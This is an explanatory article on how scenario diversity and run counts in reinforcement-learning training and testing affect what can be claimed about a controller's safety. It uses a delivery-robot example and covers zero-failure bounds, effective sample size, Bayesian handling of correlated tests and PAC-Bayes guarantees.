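# Scenario diversity and run count in reinforcement-learning training for safety

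## Episodes, scenarios and what a training record can show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Engineers use it to build controllers, the programs that operate robots, vehicles and other machines. Much of the training is simulated, because simulated attempts are inexpensive and simulated crashes hurt nobody. A controller can complete millions of simulated attempts before it operates a real machine.

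The run count is the number of attempts, and scenario diversity is how much the situations behind those attempts differ from one another. A high run count does not imply high diversity. This matters for safety because a machine at work will meet situations that its training did not contain. Whether more variety makes the controller better is a separate question from whether it entitles an assessor, the person who must judge whether the machine is safe enough, to claim more about the machine.

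### How a controller learns

It is hard to program a delivery robot by hand to cross a warehouse floor to a goal without hitting an obstacle. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the difficulty of turning raw sensor data into useful features, and those features into motor commands. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm handles both steps by working through a loop.

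At each time step the robot is in some *state*, which consists of its position and speed and the locations of the obstacle and the goal. The *policy* is the rule that maps a state to an *action*, such as braking or turning left. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. A *simulator*, the program that models the floor and the robot's physics, then computes the next state and a *reward*. The designer sets the rewards, which here are +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for hitting the obstacle and 0 otherwise. These steps repeat until the attempt ends, and the whole attempt is called an *episode*, or run. What ends an episode depends on the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that reaches its goal or falls, and a drone mission that stops after a fixed time or when the battery runs out. After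 each episode the simulator resets and the next one begins.

As the robot gains experience, the training algorithm adjusts the policy network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An untrained robot moves almost at random and often hits the obstacle. These collisions are necessary because the algorithm cannot learn from a penalty the robot has never incurred. Repeating a layout is useful because a single attempt shows the result of only one route, while a few hundred attempts let the algorithm compare passing the obstacle on the left with passing it on the right.

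### Ten thousand layouts, or ten

A *scenario* is the set of circumstances in which an episode takes place: the layout, the other actors, the weather, the dynamics and the starting state. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) formalises this as a "context", which is drawn at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the end. Many simulators derive the context from a seed, a number that a generator uses to build the entire level. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of computer games for research, in which developers train on 200 fixed levels and then evaluate on the full range of levels.

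Suppose the delivery robot's log shows 10,000 episodes. If the simulator used a new seed each time, the robot met 10,000 layouts once each. If the developer cycled through ten fixed seeds, it met ten layouts 1,000 times each. Both logs may end with the same near-perfect success rate. But with ten layouts, a policy can score well by memorising routes such as "three metres forward, then left", because the obstacle in each layout is always in the same place. With 10,000 varied layouts, a memorised route fails in almost all of them, and only a policy that reacts to where the obstacle is can earn reward reliably.

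In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) put an agent on a five-by-five grid with one goal square and one square of lava. Reaching the goal earned +1, stepping on the lava earned −1, and episodes lasted at most fifty steps. Each agent trained for a million episodes on a limited set of grids. Agents could perform perfectly on their training grids and still walk into the lava on unseen ones. The unmodified algorithm failed to avoid the lava even with 1,000 training grids, or about a thousand episodes per grid.

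### How finely to describe a scenario

There is a trap in the larger number too. The 10,000 layouts might differ only by a centimetre in the position of the obstacle. Episodes in such scenarios are near-identical: the outcome of one largely predicts the outcome of the others. To say how far two scenarios differ, one has to fix the level of detail at which to describe them, and engineers of automated vehicles have a vocabulary for this. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed functional, logical and concrete scenarios. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, trace a fourth level, the abstract scenario, to 2021 and place it between functional and logical. For the delivery robot the four could look like this:

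| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Plain language | A person crosses the aisle in front of the robot |
| Abstract | Formal constraints on how things relate | The person enters the robot's path before the robot reaches the crossing point |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Aisle width 1.5–3.0 m; robot speed 0.5–1.5 m/s; walking speed 0.8–1.6 m/s |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Aisle width 2.0 m; robot speed 1.0 m/s; walking speed 1.2 m/s |

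A simulator can run only concrete scenarios, and a logical scenario with continuous parameter ranges contains infinitely many of them. A developer who reports 10,000 training scenarios may therefore have covered thousands of kinds of situation or only variations of a single kind.

Neurohr and colleagues note that the 2018 definition of a concrete scenario left open whether the scenario fixes only the starting conditions or the whole course of events. They separate the specification that exists before execution from the trajectory that results. In reinforcement learning, the specification is the one to count. If the simulator replays a layout after the policy has changed, the robot may take another route, but it has still encountered only one layout.

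### From the design domain to a probability of failure

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers design the system. For the robot it might be dry indoor floors, aisles at least 1.5 metres wide, and people on foot but no forklifts. An ODD is a boundary and contains no frequencies. The *operational profile* supplies them: it is the probability with which each scenario occurs in real use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use the profile to define the *probability of failure per scenario* (pfs), the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from it:

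$$\text{pfs} = \int_{D} I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx$$

*D* is the space of concrete scenarios within the ODD, and *Op(x)* is the weight of scenario *x* in the profile. The indicator *I(x)* is 1 if the system fails in *x* and 0 otherwise. The pfs is the average of *I(x)*, weighted by the profile. A failure can be any event the assessor cares about, such as a collision or a near miss.

If the assessor divides the domain into logical scenarios, the integral becomes a sum of the failure probability in each scenario times that scenario's share of real use. Suppose 90% of deliveries involve only a fixed obstacle, and the robot fails in 0.1% of those. In another 9% a person crosses, and the robot fails in 2% of those. In the last 1% a pallet half blocks the goal, and the robot fails in 30% of those. The pfs is 0.0009 + 0.0018 + 0.0030 = 0.0057, or 57 failures in 10,000 deliveries, and the rarest scenario accounts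 for more than half of them. An assessor whose runs all had only a fixed obstacle would expect about ten failures in 10,000.

The formula applies only when the scenario determines the outcome. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), which sets out the same kind of calculation for a safety function that responds to demands, states the conditions for this as a fixed configuration, fixed reset conditions and a deterministic response. Under those conditions, a second run of an unchanged controller in the same concrete scenario adds no information. With sensor noise or random actions, *I(x)* becomes a probability between 0 and 1, and repeated runs help to estimate it for that one scenario. The paper also stresses that an ordinary confidence interval on the failure rate requires independent outcomes. Independence is an assumption about the test and does not follow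 from the definition of failure probability.

### A better controller and a better-founded claim

Varied training scenarios change the controller, whereas varied test scenarios change what an assessor may claim about it once training has ended. For example, one developer might train the robot on 10,000 layouts and never try it on a fresh one, while a competitor trains on ten layouts and then tests the finished robot on 10,000 fresh ones that follow the operational profile. The first robot is probably better, but nobody knows its pfs. The competitor's robot may well be poor, but its assessor can state its pfs within a narrow margin.

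Zhao and colleagues draw on a similar distinction in software testing. Debug testing is used to find defects to repair, typically without regard to the operational profile, while acceptance testing samples from that profile to assess the system as it stands. Finding more defects does not always make a system much safer in use. They cite E. Adams's study of large IBM systems, in which more than 60% of faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Repairing many of those faults can matter less than repairing a few that each cause a failure every five years. Similarly, training on unusual layouts may increase diversity without removing the common failure.

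*Sufficiency of training data*, the University of York's guidance on assurance (the work of justifying confidence in a system), requires developers to show both that the training data cover all operating scenarios in the defined environment and that performance on test data does not fall significantly below performance on training data. Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that training or testing has exercised. Good coverage does not replace the test result, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the remaining risk is unknown even at 100% coverage.

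### Why training runs are not test runs

The policy changes as training episodes accumulate, so the training log is not a test of any single controller. Suppose the robot hit something in 1,000 of its 10,000 episodes, and 900 of those collisions happened in the first 3,000. The overall rate of 10% does not describe any controller that could be deployed. The usual statistical models assume a constant probability of failure. Zhao and colleagues warn that software updates can break this assumption, and every adjustment of the network during training is a software update.

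Looking only at the last 1,000 episodes removes most of that problem but leaves a worse one, because the algorithm adjusted the policy to raise reward in exactly these layouts. The policy would do well in them whether it had learned to avoid obstacles or had learned ten routes. Exploration distorts the log in the opposite direction, because random actions cause some collisions that the deployed policy would not repeat. In the grid experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the share of actions taken at random fell to 5% during training and was zero at test time.

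An assessor therefore needs runs of the policy with learning switched off, in scenarios that were not used in training. To estimate pfs, those scenarios must also follow the operational profile rather than the mix used in training, which developers may choose to suit the learning. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) called it customary to train and test on the same environments, and three years later Kirk and colleagues still found much research doing so. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) says this practice usually hides how badly agents transfer to new environments. It adds that an average over test environments can also hide failures, so analysts should look for the particular cases in which an agent fails.

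The more the held-out scenarios differ from the training scenarios, the more broadly the claim applies. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of language-model agents, distinguishes unseen tasks in a familiar environment from unseen environments, which may differ in their states, actions and dynamics. For the robot, a new layout in the same warehouse is an unseen task, and a new warehouse is an unseen environment. If developers repeatedly choose between versions of the controller by their scores on the held-out set, they fit the controller to that set, and it becomes less useful as a test.

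*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that separate training and test sets are misleading in reinforcement learning, because the experience gathered in training and the evaluation of the policy are so closely related. It instead classifies states by whether the agent reaches them by following its own policy, can reach them only through other behaviour, or cannot reach them at all. The objection is persuasive because a robot that always passes a pillar on the left has little or no experience of the right-hand side, even in a layout it has crossed 1,000 times. That seems a good reason to test from unusual starting positions as well as in new layouts, but not to give up held-out runs.

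### What the episode count leaves out

The episode count is the easiest figure to report. The simulator adds one at every reset, nobody has to define a scenario first, and the total grows with computing time whether or not anything new happens. The count does not show how many scenarios the runs covered, how much those scenarios differed, how their mix compared with the operational profile, or which version of the policy produced each run. In *Autonomics*, whose running example is a delivery vehicle on a factory floor, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) reject "volume of stimuli", such as miles driven, as an insufficient metric for testing, and an episode count is the same sort of metric.

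Counting scenarios instead solves only part of the problem. *SceML* (2021), a framework for modelling tests of automated vehicles, gives an example in which a vehicle turns right while a bicycle crosses the street. The lane is 2.5 to 3.5 metres wide, the vehicle moves at 1.0 to 2.0 metres per second and the bicycle at 0.8 to 1.2. Those ranges yield 605 concrete scenarios in steps of 0.1 and 418,241 in steps of 0.01, all involving the same right turn and the same bicycle. The assessor would like to know the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would give as precise an estimate as the dependent runs already made.

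## How much evidence repeated runs give

Suppose the delivery robot's network no longer changes after training, and an assessor runs the robot in scenarios drawn at random from the operational profile. The robot never fails in these runs. The lowest pfs (the chance of failure in a random scenario) that the assessor may claim depends on the number of runs and on whether each run could have turned out differently from the earlier ones.

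### The zero-failure bound

If the runs are independent and the pfs is θ, the robot survives one run with probability 1 − θ and all *n* runs with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. A robot with a pfs of 1% would get through 100 runs without a failure 37% of the time, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence against 1%. It would get through 1,000 runs only about four times in 100,000. The 95% upper bound is the θ at which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5%:

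$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive the same rule for automated driving, where the factor rises to about 9.2 for 99.99% confidence. Their test also works for records that contain failures. At 95% confidence, one failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n* and two failures to about 6.3/*n*.

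Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that if the software's failure probability is worse than such a bound, the software has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. This describes the test procedure. To conclude that the failure probability is below the bound with 95% probability, the assessor would also need an opinion, formed before the test, about how likely the robot is to fail.

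After 10,000 independent runs without a failure, the bound is 0.03%, or three failures in 10,000 deliveries. Now suppose the assessor drew only 100 scenarios and replayed each one 100 times in a deterministic simulator. Because the outcomes repeat, 9,900 of the runs had no chance of exposing a new failure. The probability of a clean log is (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰, which makes *n* equal to 100 and the bound about 3%. An assessor who enters 10,000 into the formula overstates the evidence a hundredfold. The same total allows other combinations:

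| Scenarios drawn | Identical runs of each | 95% upper bound on pfs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 95% |

Every row assumes that the scenarios come from the operational profile.

### Proving a road vehicle safe by driving it

The rule of three shows why a developer can hardly prove by driving that an automated vehicle is safe. German roads had 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, or one per 250 million kilometres, according to the government figures that Gottschalk and colleagues use. A developer would need about 750 million kilometres without a death to show at 95% confidence that an automated vehicle is no worse, and 7.5 billion to show that it is ten times better. Kalra and Paddock had earlier estimated the requirement at hundreds of millions to billions of kilometres.

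Driving that distance also gives evidence about only one version of the vehicle. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) point out in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* that a change to most modules would in principle require the developer to repeat the whole campaign. Further training of a learned controller is such a change.

A camera records 20 to 30 images per second, but counting each one as a separate test of the perception system would overstate the evidence, because consecutive images show almost the same scene. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that images less than a metre apart are probably highly correlated and that little correlation remains after ten metres. They call this assumption ad hoc, and it alone changes the number of usable images by a factor of ten. Even with their most favourable figures, the test would need 1.5 trillion labelled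 images. Labelling them would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues treat the dependence more cautiously. In their example, a car approaches a stationary object and receives several distance estimates while it still has room to brake. If there were five estimates, each with an independent 10% chance of missing the object, all five would miss only once in 100,000 approaches. But the errors may well be dependent, because the sensor receives nearly the same input each time. The paper therefore uses the smallest chance that any single estimate misses as an upper bound on the chance that they all miss. Here the bound is still 10%, because in the worst case all five estimates miss on the same approaches.

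Another possible shortcut is to build two perception systems and test each separately. If their errors are independent, the chance that both fail is the product of their individual failure rates, which are larger and so take far less data to verify. Gottschalk and colleagues tried this on small image-classification datasets. Even the networks that differed most in training data, architecture and starting weights made errors with a correlation close to 0.6.

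### Effective sample size

Most replayed runs differ somewhat because of sensor noise or random actions, but they are not independent, so a repeat gives some information, though less than a new scenario would. Medical and educational researchers have the same problem when they sample whole clinics or seminar groups, whose members tend to resemble one another. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, where the groups are farms or villages, attributes the variation to two sources, the group and the individual. For the robot, the group is the scenario and the individual is the run.

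Let σ_b² be the variance between scenarios, which is large if the robot nearly always passes some and nearly always fails others. Let σ_w² be the variance between runs within a scenario. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total that lies between scenarios:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

At ρ = 1 the scenario settles the outcome, and at ρ = 0 it makes no difference. If the assessor draws *k* scenarios and runs each *m* times, the estimated failure rate has the variance

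$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{km} = \frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}{km}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The fraction on the right is the variance that *km* independent runs would have. The bracket is the *design effect*, by which planners of group trials multiply the sample size, as *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* explains. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

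$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For 100 scenarios with 100 runs each, the results are:

| ρ | Effective sample size | Limit with endless repeats (*k*/ρ) | Approximate zero-failure bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 0.9 | 111 | 111 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 1,000 | 0.33% |
| 0 | 10,000 | none | 0.03% |

More repeats never raise the effective sample size above *k*/ρ. At ρ = 0.9, a million runs of each of the 100 scenarios would be equivalent to 111 independent runs. Running eleven more scenarios once each would add as much as all the runs after the first of each original scenario. For the same reason, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* advises trial planners that the number of groups usually matters more than their size.

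The formula assumes every scenario has the same number of runs, but a real log may contain some scenarios thousands of times and others twice. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, the plan for a study of stroke patients, uses Kerry and Bland's version for groups of unequal size, 1 + ρ[(cv² + 1)*m* − 1]. Here *m* is the average number of runs per scenario, and cv is the standard deviation of that number divided by *m*. If the standard deviation equals the average, so that cv = 1, the effective sample size at ρ = 0.1 falls from 917 to 478.

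### What value ρ takes

In educational studies, most intraclass correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. A fixed controller in a deterministic simulator has an intraclass correlation of 1. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation for AI agents built on language models. They ran the agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, which requires reasoning and tool use, and on each of 50 questions sampled from FRAMES, which requires finding and combining documents. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on the full GAIA set and from 0.50 to 0.74 on the FRAMES sample.

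In their FRAMES data, GPT-5 with web search answered 77.3% correctly over 3,200 runs. With ρ = 0.496, the correction reduces those runs to an effective sample size of about 99. One formula in the paper treats all runs as independent and would give a margin of about ±1.5 percentage points. The paper reports a much wider interval, 68.9% to 85.8%, which is close to what 99 independent runs would give.

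These figures should not be applied to a warehouse robot, because ρ depends on the mix of scenarios as well as on the controller. A set that combines open aisles with half-blocked goals will have a higher ρ than open aisles alone, since the difference between the two kinds adds variance between scenarios. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) avoids pooling scores across tasks because differences between the task averages would inflate the intraclass correlation above its value in any single task.

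### An approximation in the last column

*Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* defines the design effect as a ratio of two variances. It describes how precisely a test estimates a failure rate. The zero-failure bound depends instead on the probability of seeing no failures at all, which ρ alone does not determine. Using the effective sample size in the bound, as the table does, is therefore an approximation.

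Two imaginary warehouses show how rough the estimate can be. Both have a ρ of about 0.1, and in both the assessor runs 100 scenarios 100 times each without a failure. In the first warehouse, the robot fails only in a few hazardous scenarios, and in those it fails in one run out of ten. A hundred repeats would almost certainly expose such a scenario, so the absence of failures limits the share of hazardous scenarios to about 3% and the pfs to about 0.3%, close to the 0.33% in the table. In the second warehouse, nine scenarios out of ten have a small, independent chance of failure in every run, and in the remaining tenth all repeats have the same outcome. There the absence of failures limits the pfs to about 0.033%, roughly a tenth of the limit for the first warehouse.

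The approximation is cautious in both cases, but only if the assessor knows ρ. The assessor cannot estimate ρ from a log with no failures, because there is no variance to divide between scenarios and runs. They could estimate it from near misses or from an earlier version of the robot, but those values may not match the ρ for the failures of interest. The safest choice is to set ρ to 1 and count only the scenarios.

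### When the assessor is unsure about independence

An assessor can include uncertainty about the dependence between tests in the calculation instead of choosing a single value for it. Salako and Zhao (2022) do this with Bayesian inference in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities form the *prior*, which the assessor then updates using the test results.

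To describe dependent runs, they use a model that J. Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters: *x*, the overall probability of failure per run, and λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. For the failure rate to stay constant over time, a failure must follow a success with probability (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*). If λ equals *x*, the runs are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in clusters with long successful stretches between them. The probability of *n* runs without a failure is

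$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

A robot that fails in one run out of 1,000 has about a 0.005% chance of completing 10,000 runs without a failure if the runs are independent. At λ = 0.9, the chance is 37%. At λ = 1, every run repeats the outcome of the first, so the chance is 99.9% however long the test lasts.

The assessor does not know *x* or λ and may find it hard to justify a complete prior for them. Salako and Zhao instead ask for a few statements of belief. The assessor gives the confidence θ that the failure probability meets a strict engineering goal ε (their θ is a degree of belief, not the pfs in the zero-failure bound). The assessor also gives φ₁ and φ₂, the beliefs that successive runs are negatively and positively dependent, respectively, which leaves 1 − φ₁ − φ₂ as the belief that they are independent. Many priors fit these statements, and the method,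 *conservative Bayesian inference*, finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the required bound *b* after the test.

In one of their examples, the assessor is 75% confident before testing that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000, and wants to show that it is at most 1 in 10,000. With a 5% belief in positive dependence, their formula gives the following confidence after a clean record:

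| Runs without failure | No doubt about independence | 5% belief in positive dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

With the 5% doubt, confidence peaks at about 90% and then falls towards zero, although the robot never fails. Even a good robot, with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, would complete 500,000 independent runs without a failure less than 1% of the time. If all runs repeated the first, a robot just worse than the requirement would almost always complete them without a failure. As the failure-free record grows, the second explanation becomes more likely than the first, which is why confidence falls. Salako and Zhao mention ordinary ways the second explanation could be true, such as test cases that are unrepresentatively easy or a checking program that overlooks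 failures.

The fall in confidence depends on the assumption that the robot cannot be perfect. For a nuclear protection system simple enough to be free of faults, ε can be zero. A clean record is then also evidence that the system is perfect, and confidence rises towards θ/(θ + (1 − *b*)φ₂). With 70% prior confidence in perfection and a 5% belief in positive dependence, that limit is 93%. Salako and Zhao do not expect software for automated vehicles to be free of faults, because it relies on machine learning in a complex task, and the same reasoning applies to a learned warehouse controller.

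A few failures can help, because a record with both failures and successes rules out perfect dependence. If many successes follow, confidence can approach certainty, but this takes far more runs, and each additional failure lengthens the test considerably. If the failures are isolated and the initial belief in positive dependence is at least as strong as the confidence in the engineering goal, the method gives zero confidence however long the test lasts.

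Assuming independence does little harm in some circumstances. In the paper's examples, the cautious and ordinary calculations give nearly the same result at the start of a test, and they stay close for longer if the assessor had strong evidence for the system beforehand. A belief in negative dependence, where failures and successes tend to alternate, has almost no effect on the conclusion from a clean record. If the system might be perfect, a small enough belief in positive dependence leaves the bound close to its value under independence. If the system cannot be perfect, assuming independence is far more dangerous. After 100,000 clean runs with ε at 1 in 100,000, the 99% bound is 0.000047 under independence, but a φ₂ of only 0.35% raises it to 0.1, about two thousand times as high.

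A result this extreme depends on the worst-case prior, and an assessor who can justify a more detailed prior need not accept it. The Klotz model is also an imperfect fit for replayed scenarios. It links each run only to the one before, whereas a replay links runs of the same scenario wherever they appear in the log. If the simulator shuffles 100 scenarios, neighbouring runs look almost unrelated, although the log still contains only 100 different cases. Salako and Zhao list dependence between runs separated in time as something the model cannot represent. Counting the scenarios is simpler and more reliable for a replay log with known scenario labels, while their method is more useful where the source of the dependence is unknown.

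### What repeated runs are good for

Repeated runs of a scenario show how often the robot fails in that scenario. Suppose a person crosses the aisle in front of the robot, and sensor noise makes the robot hit that person in 2% of runs. A single run would miss the problem 98% of the time. If the assessor runs the scenario 149 times without a failure, the zero-failure bound is 2%. The independence assumption is reasonable here if the simulator draws fresh noise for each run, because the claim concerns only this scenario.

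Repeated runs also separate luck from skill. If one version of the robot passes a difficult scenario and another fails it, one run of each is not enough to tell which is better. Mustahsan and colleagues describe two agents that both score 73%, one with an intraclass correlation of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. The first mostly succeeds on the same tasks each time, while the second often gets different results on the same task. The authors recommend comparing agents task by task when they face the same tasks, for instance with McNemar's test, which counts the tasks that only one of the two gets right.

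Measuring ρ takes more than two or three repeats. On the hardest GAIA questions, the estimated ρ for GPT-4o with search was 0.43 with two runs per question and fell to 0.30 with 64. The estimates settled after roughly 8 to 16 runs per question on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest.

Mustahsan and colleagues go further and say that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation (ρ) improves too. Their own results are evidence against that rule. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5 had a ρ of 0.63, about twice that of GPT-4o, which they interpret as greater consistency. But the figures they report imply that the variance between runs of the same question also rose, from about 0.04 to 0.09. ρ increased because the variance between questions grew even more, since GPT-4o failed nearly all of the questions while GPT-5 solved some and not others. An assessor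 should therefore look at the run-to-run variance itself, which Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting. The assessor should also look at the failure rate in each scenario, because the run-to-run variance is zero both for an agent that always fails and for one that never does.

The third use is to check a known hazard. If the robot used to clip a certain pillar in one run out of ten, 29 clean runs in that scenario after retraining give 95% confidence that the rate there is now below 10%, but they provide no evidence about the other pillars.

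A developer often suspects that the robot fails in a certain kind of situation without knowing exactly where. Concentrating runs on those situations can find the fault faster. Zhao and colleagues show this with a simple model in which one fault causes all failures and the developer repairs it as soon as a test exposes it. Suppose the robot fails in half of all scenarios with a pallet near the goal, and these scenarios make up 0.1% of deliveries. The pfs is then 0.05%, and 1,000 runs drawn from the operational profile have a 61% chance of missing the fault. If the developer instead divides the domain into 20 classes, one of which contains the pallet scenarios, and gives each class 50 runs, the runs in the pallet class will almost certainly reveal the fault.

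The advantage disappears when the fault lies in a common class. If the robot fails in one out of 1,000 scenarios in a class that makes up half of all deliveries, the pfs is again 0.05% and the random runs again miss the fault 61% of the time. With 50 runs in that class, the chance of missing it is 95%. Concentrating runs on a suspected class therefore helps when the suspicion is right and the class is rare in use. Runs chosen this way no longer follow the operational profile, so the assessor must weight each class by its share of real use before counting them towards the pfs.

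### Dividing a fixed budget

With a total of *B* = *km* runs, the variance of the estimated failure rate is σ_b²/*k* + σ_w²/*B*. Only the first term depends on how the assessor divides the runs, and it shrinks with each additional scenario, so the best estimate comes from running as many scenarios as possible once each. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways of dividing 400 runs when the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. A hundred tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. By the same formula, 400 tasks with one run each would cut the remaining standard error by almost half. Once no more tasks are available, only repeated runs can reduce the variance.

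This calculation treats a new scenario as costing no more than a repeat. In a simulator that builds layouts from seeds, that is nearly true. On a test track, staff may need an hour to rearrange the obstacles and a minute to run the robot again. If preparing a scenario costs as much as *c* runs, the variance for a given total cost is lowest at about

$$m = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

runs per scenario. With *c* = 50, this gives about 21 runs at ρ = 0.1, seven at ρ = 0.5 and only two at ρ = 0.9.

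An assessor who wants both to bound the pfs and to learn about chance failures can divide the budget. Of 10,000 simulated runs, 9,000 could go to fresh scenarios from the operational profile, one run each. If none fails, the bound is 0.033%, compared with 0.030% for the full 10,000. The remaining 1,000 runs could replay the 20 scenarios in which the robot came closest to a collision, 50 times each. If one of these scenarios has a failure that occurs in one run out of ten, the 50 replays have a more than 99% chance of showing it at least once.

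## What the scenarios seen say about those not seen

The zero-failure bound applies when an assessor can run the finished robot in fresh random scenarios, which is often not possible. If the developer has used every available layout for training, a result from learning theory puts an upper bound on the failure rate in new scenarios using only the training scenarios. If the developer has only a log of past deliveries and wants to know which kinds of delivery it lacks, statisticians estimate the *missing mass*, the total probability of the scenario types that have not yet appeared.

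### A bound that counts environments

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, train robots in a set of example environments and calculate how badly the robots could do in new ones. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". An environment here is everything outside the robot that affects the episode, such as the obstacles, the wind or the object to grasp, so it corresponds to a scenario. The developer has *N* environments, drawn independently from a distribution *D*, and does not need to know *D*. Each episode has a cost between 0 and 1. For obstacle avoidance, the cost is 1 if the robot collides and 0 otherwise.

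The method uses a guarantee from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples such as photographs. Here the environment replaces the photograph, and the robot's whole path through it replaces the label. In the basic version, the policy and the environment together determine the path, so each environment counts as one data point no matter how often it is replayed.

The training algorithm produces a probability distribution *P* over policies, and the robot draws its policy from *P*. Before seeing any training environment, the developer must choose a starting distribution *P*₀, called the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following bound then holds:

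$$C_D(P) \;\le\; C_S(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

- *C*_D(*P*) is the expected cost in new environments from the same distribution, which the developer wants to limit.
- *C*_S(*P*) is the average cost in the *N* training environments.
- KL(*P* ‖ *P*₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the distribution over policies away from the prior. A large value means that the developer fitted the policies closely to these particular environments.
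- δ is the accepted chance that the training environments were so unrepresentative that the bound is false. A smaller δ makes the bound looser.
- *N* is the number of training environments. The number of episodes does not appear.

Suppose a developer has 50 candidate policies, gives each the same prior probability, and sets δ to 0.01. If training leaves all 50 equally likely, the divergence is 0. If it selects a single policy, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9. With 1,000 environments, the square-root term is 0.066 in the first case and 0.080 in the second. With 10,000 environments, it is about a third as large, at 0.022 and 0.026.

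The bound holds for any prior, even a poor guess, unless the developer tunes the prior on the training layouts, because the divergence then no longer accounts for all the fitting.

### What extra episodes in the same environments add

With 50 policies and deterministic episodes, the developer can run every policy once in every environment and know the training cost exactly. If the policies are neural networks with continuously adjustable weights, there are infinitely many, so the developer has to estimate the training cost by sampling. Majumdar and colleagues draw *L* policies from *P* and run each one in all *N* environments. The uncertainty in that estimate depends on ln(2/δ′)/*L*, where δ′ is a second accepted chance of error. The uncertainty about new environments depends on *N* alone.

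One of their experiments used 100 environments and 30,000 sampled policies, or three million evaluation episodes. By their formula, this many samples leave the training cost uncertain by well under one percentage point. Even so, the guarantee was only that the policies would collide in at most 22.4% of new environments, while they actually collided in about 7.5%. Nearly all of that gap was due to having only 100 environments, so another three million episodes in them would hardly have reduced it.

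Extra runs might help more in Majumdar and colleagues' grasping experiment, which had 2,000 training objects but an *L* of only 1,000. At a training cost near 18%, the sampling uncertainty alone would add about five percentage points to the bound. They suggest that a larger *L* could tighten the bound, but they didn't test this.

### A hundred times as many environments

Their main experiment resembles the delivery robot's task. A simulated ground vehicle drives at 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders, measures distances along 20 rays, and must avoid a collision for five seconds. The 50 candidate policies all steer away from nearby obstacles and differ only in how strongly they weight the distances along each ray. Majumdar and colleagues computed the bound at 99% confidence for four training-set sizes, then estimated the true collision rate in 100,000 further environments.

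| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate | True collision rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 |
| 500 | 0.135 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 |

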